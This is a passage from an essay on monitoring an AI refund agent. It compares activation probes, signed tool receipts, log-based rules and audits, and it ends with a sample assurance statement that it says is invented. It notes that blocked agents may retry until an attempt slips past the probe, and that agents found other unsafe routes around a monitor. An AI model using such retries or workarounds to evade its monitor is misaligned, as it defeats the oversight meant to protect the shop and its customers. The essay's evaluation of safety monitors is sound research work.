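The false alarm rates are less encouraging. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, probes on the later layers of the largest models also flagged about 34% of correct ones, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50–60%. If a large model made 1,000 calls and 110 were wrong, roughly the error rate in the study, the monitor would flag 99 wrong calls and about 303 correct ones. Each model's test set contained only 225 calls, with between 20 and 37 errors, so the 90% threshold depends on very few cases.

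More importantly for the shop, the labels used to train these probes don't depend on whether the item was returned. If a customer asks for a refund on order 17 and the agent calls issue_refund for order 17 with the right amount, the call counts as correct on the benchmark even if the item never left the customer's house. A probe trained on such labels might catch a refund for the wrong order, but it is not a probe for K returned. The tasks were also short and clean, without the long conversations that have disrupted other probes.

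A monitor also changes what the agent does next, since an agent whose call is blocked may try again. Suppose a customer with a missing item keeps arguing and the agent attempts the refund five times. Each attempt comes from a new context, so the probe could err on any of the five. If it errs 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 4.9%. The shop should therefore state its error rate per request rather than per call.

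Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study they review, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. No other study has confirmed this result, but it is a good reason to test the agent and the monitor together.

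### Past refunds

An auditor can use evidence that nobody had when the agent acted, such as last week's stocktake. If the shop stored the exact context and kept the same model, the auditor can also recompute the activations. Yeats and colleagues did something similar because their fast generation software exposed only the last layer's activations. They fed the finished transcripts through a slower implementation to get those of the other layers.

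Suppose the shop issued 2,000 refunds last month and the auditor finds 12 items that never came back. Those 12 refunds broke the rule, because the agent can't know an item was returned if it wasn't. The other 1,988 may include lucky guesses, and their transcripts don't show what the agent would have done if the record had been different. The auditor could replay a transcript with "returned" changed to "not returned" and see whether the agent still issues the refund, but that would be a new experiment on the model.

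Because the auditor checked every refund, the count of 12 is exact for last month. Applying it to next month requires assuming that the cases will be similar. The audit also leaves out customers whom the monitor refused, because perhaps nobody checked the shelf for them. To learn how often the monitor turns away people who did return their items, the shop has to check some of the refused requests too.

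### Evidence in the log instead

The shop could drop the probe and require evidence that a program can check. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes signed receipts. The scaffold runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, a fingerprint of its input and output, the time, and key facts from the result. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. If the agent claims to have looked up order 17 and no valid receipt exists, the claim is false. (The published signature does not cover the key facts, so a shop that relies on them should sign them too.)

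Basu tested this on 1,200 responses with planted errors and 600 clean ones. The system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their individual rates average 87%.

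A receipt shows what a tool returned. A temporal rule of the kind that Kamath and colleagues enforce with Agent-C can make the refund depend on that receipt, and could require the receipt to be for a lookup of the order being refunded.

Rules of this kind work best on structured data. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) extends them to tools that reply in ordinary prose by having a language model assign each reply one of a few labels. A program then checks the labels against the rules, blocks tool calls that would break the rules, and suggests what the agent should do first. On retail tasks, the share that the agent got right in all five attempts rose from 21% to 40% with GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 23% to 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

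The labelling model can misread a reply, so the guarantee is again partly statistical. The rules can also be wrong. MENTOR uses language models to translate a company's manual into logic, and Anand and colleagues do not claim the translation is always correct. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, only 24.8–34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

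| Case | Log rule | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked up the order | Catches it | Should catch it, if training included such cases |
| The agent looked up a different order | Catches it | May miss it |
| The right record is in the context, but the agent overlooked or misread it | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A warehouse worker confirmed the return by message, and nobody queried the database | Blocks a refund the agent was entitled to make | Can recognise the return |
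| The database is wrong | Misses it | Misses it |

If the shop only wants to avoid wrong refunds, the log rule is the better choice. A program can check exactly whether the record is marked "returned", and if it is, a refund is probably right even if the agent overlooked the entry. The probe is useful when the requirement is about the agent itself, or when no single field holds the answer. For example, a breach may be apparent only from scattered messages, and a patient's name may come from the model's training and never appear in a log. A shop that rents a model through a text-only interface has to use the log rule, because it cannot read the activations.

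### Is text ever enough?

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* argues against relying on text with two impossibility proofs. One concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model must answer correctly in a world where the study exists and abstain in a world where it doesn't, each with probability at least 0.9. Because the question is the same in both worlds, the model's response probabilities are too. It would therefore have to answer with probability at least 0.9 and also abstain with probability at least 0.9, which is impossible because the two probabilities can't sum to more than 1.

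This proof is correct, but it limits what a model can do without information about the world. It would still hold if the supervisor could read every activation. It also doesn't apply to a refund agent that can query the database, because that agent's response depends on more than the customer's question.

The other proof covers models that look things up. It assumes that the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking, and that verifying some plausible response would take more than that. The supervisor then sees the same thing whether the response is true or invented and gives the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to tell the two cases apart. For refunds, this assumption is usually false, because checking the shelf takes little effort.

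The paper also defines text narrowly, as the model's final response. It excludes retrieval traces and cryptographically bound provenance from the result, so it does not rule out signed receipts. The proofs support the claim that a supervisor who has only the agent's message, and lacks the resources to check it, may be unable to tell whether it is true, but they do not show that the supervisor needs a probe.

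The experiments tested four small models on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models' stated confidence predicted accuracy with an AUC of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than chance. Reversing the ranking would turn an AUC of 0.28 into 0.72, so stated confidence is still informative if the reversal holds on new questions. The best internal signal, with an AUC of 0.757, was entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

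When 30% of the answers could be checked, choosing the longest ones raised accuracy from 75.8% to 87.6%, and choosing by entropy raised it to 90.2%. Entropy failed on citations, where the models were more confident about invented sources than real ones. Adding an external check that looked up the cited sources raised accuracy to 91.8%. Entropy is computed from the model's output probabilities, so these results are not evidence for probes on activations.

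### What voids the guarantee

A probe's direction d refers to particular activations in a particular network. If a new model has the same number of activations, the old probe will still run on it, but the scores may mean nothing. This is more dangerous than a different number of activations, because then the probe could not run and the shop would notice. The shop should therefore record exactly which weights it tested and refuse to run the probe on any others.

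Training a new probe does not restore the old error rate, so the shop has to measure the rate again. Yeats and colleagues compared two models built on the same Llama base, each with its own probe. The AUROC was 0.90–0.95 for the general assistant and 0.72–0.83 for the model trained specifically to call tools. Part of this gap may be due to the types of error, since 37% of the assistant's calls had an argument of the wrong type, compared with 5% of the other model's, and such errors may be easier to detect. Further training of the same model can also void the guarantee, because it can change the activations that the probe reads.

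A new domain can void the guarantee even if the model stays the same. A probe tested on clothing returns may fail on furniture that arrives in several parcels, and the share of items already back may differ too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* similarly warns that entropy thresholds from its balanced set of questions will not carry over directly to real use. Changes to the scaffold, the tools or the refund rule also require new tests, since they can change the agent's context or the set of possible runs.

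The log rule is less fragile. It still works after a model update because the scaffold writes the log, but it fails if the warehouse starts marking parcels "returned" before opening them. A model checker's proof holds only while its description of the system is accurate. If the probe's guarantee no longer holds, the shop can ask the warehouse about every refund until the probe passes its tests again.

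### An assurance statement for the refund agent

In the example below, the shop combines the probe with a log rule and claims that at least 99% of the resulting refunds are for items that have been returned. By the earlier result of Zamir and Moses, such a success rate means that the agent's information usually makes the return highly probable, which is still weaker than K returned. The details and test results are invented.

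| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Refund only if the agent knows the item was returned |
| Sense | "Knows" means that the agent's context makes it highly probable that the item is back. We do not claim certainty |
| Boundary | The model, the text in its context when it begins the refund call, and the probe and log rule that can block the call. Unopened files and other agents are outside |
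| Clock | Tokens. The probe reads the last token before the one that opens the call |
| Readout | A linear probe on layer 40, trained on whole transcripts that staff labelled by checking the shelf. The log rule also requires a signed receipt for a lookup of the same order with the result "returned" |
| Tests | The probe passed tests on negation, false customer claims, long arguments and an unseen product category. Swapping the activations along its direction changed the refund decision, and random directions had little effect. Staff then checked the shelf for 299 randomly chosen refunds that the probe and log rule had allowed, and found every item |
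| Threshold | Refund at a calibrated score above 0.975. Ask the warehouse between 0.5 and 0.975. Refuse for now below 0.5 |
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the item is back in at least 99% of the refunds that the probe and log rule allow |
| Scope | Clothing orders, conversations in English of up to 40 messages, and customers with one open order, using the tested weights and scaffold |
| Void if | The weights, scaffold, tools, refund rule or returns process change, or the mix of requests differs clearly from the test month |
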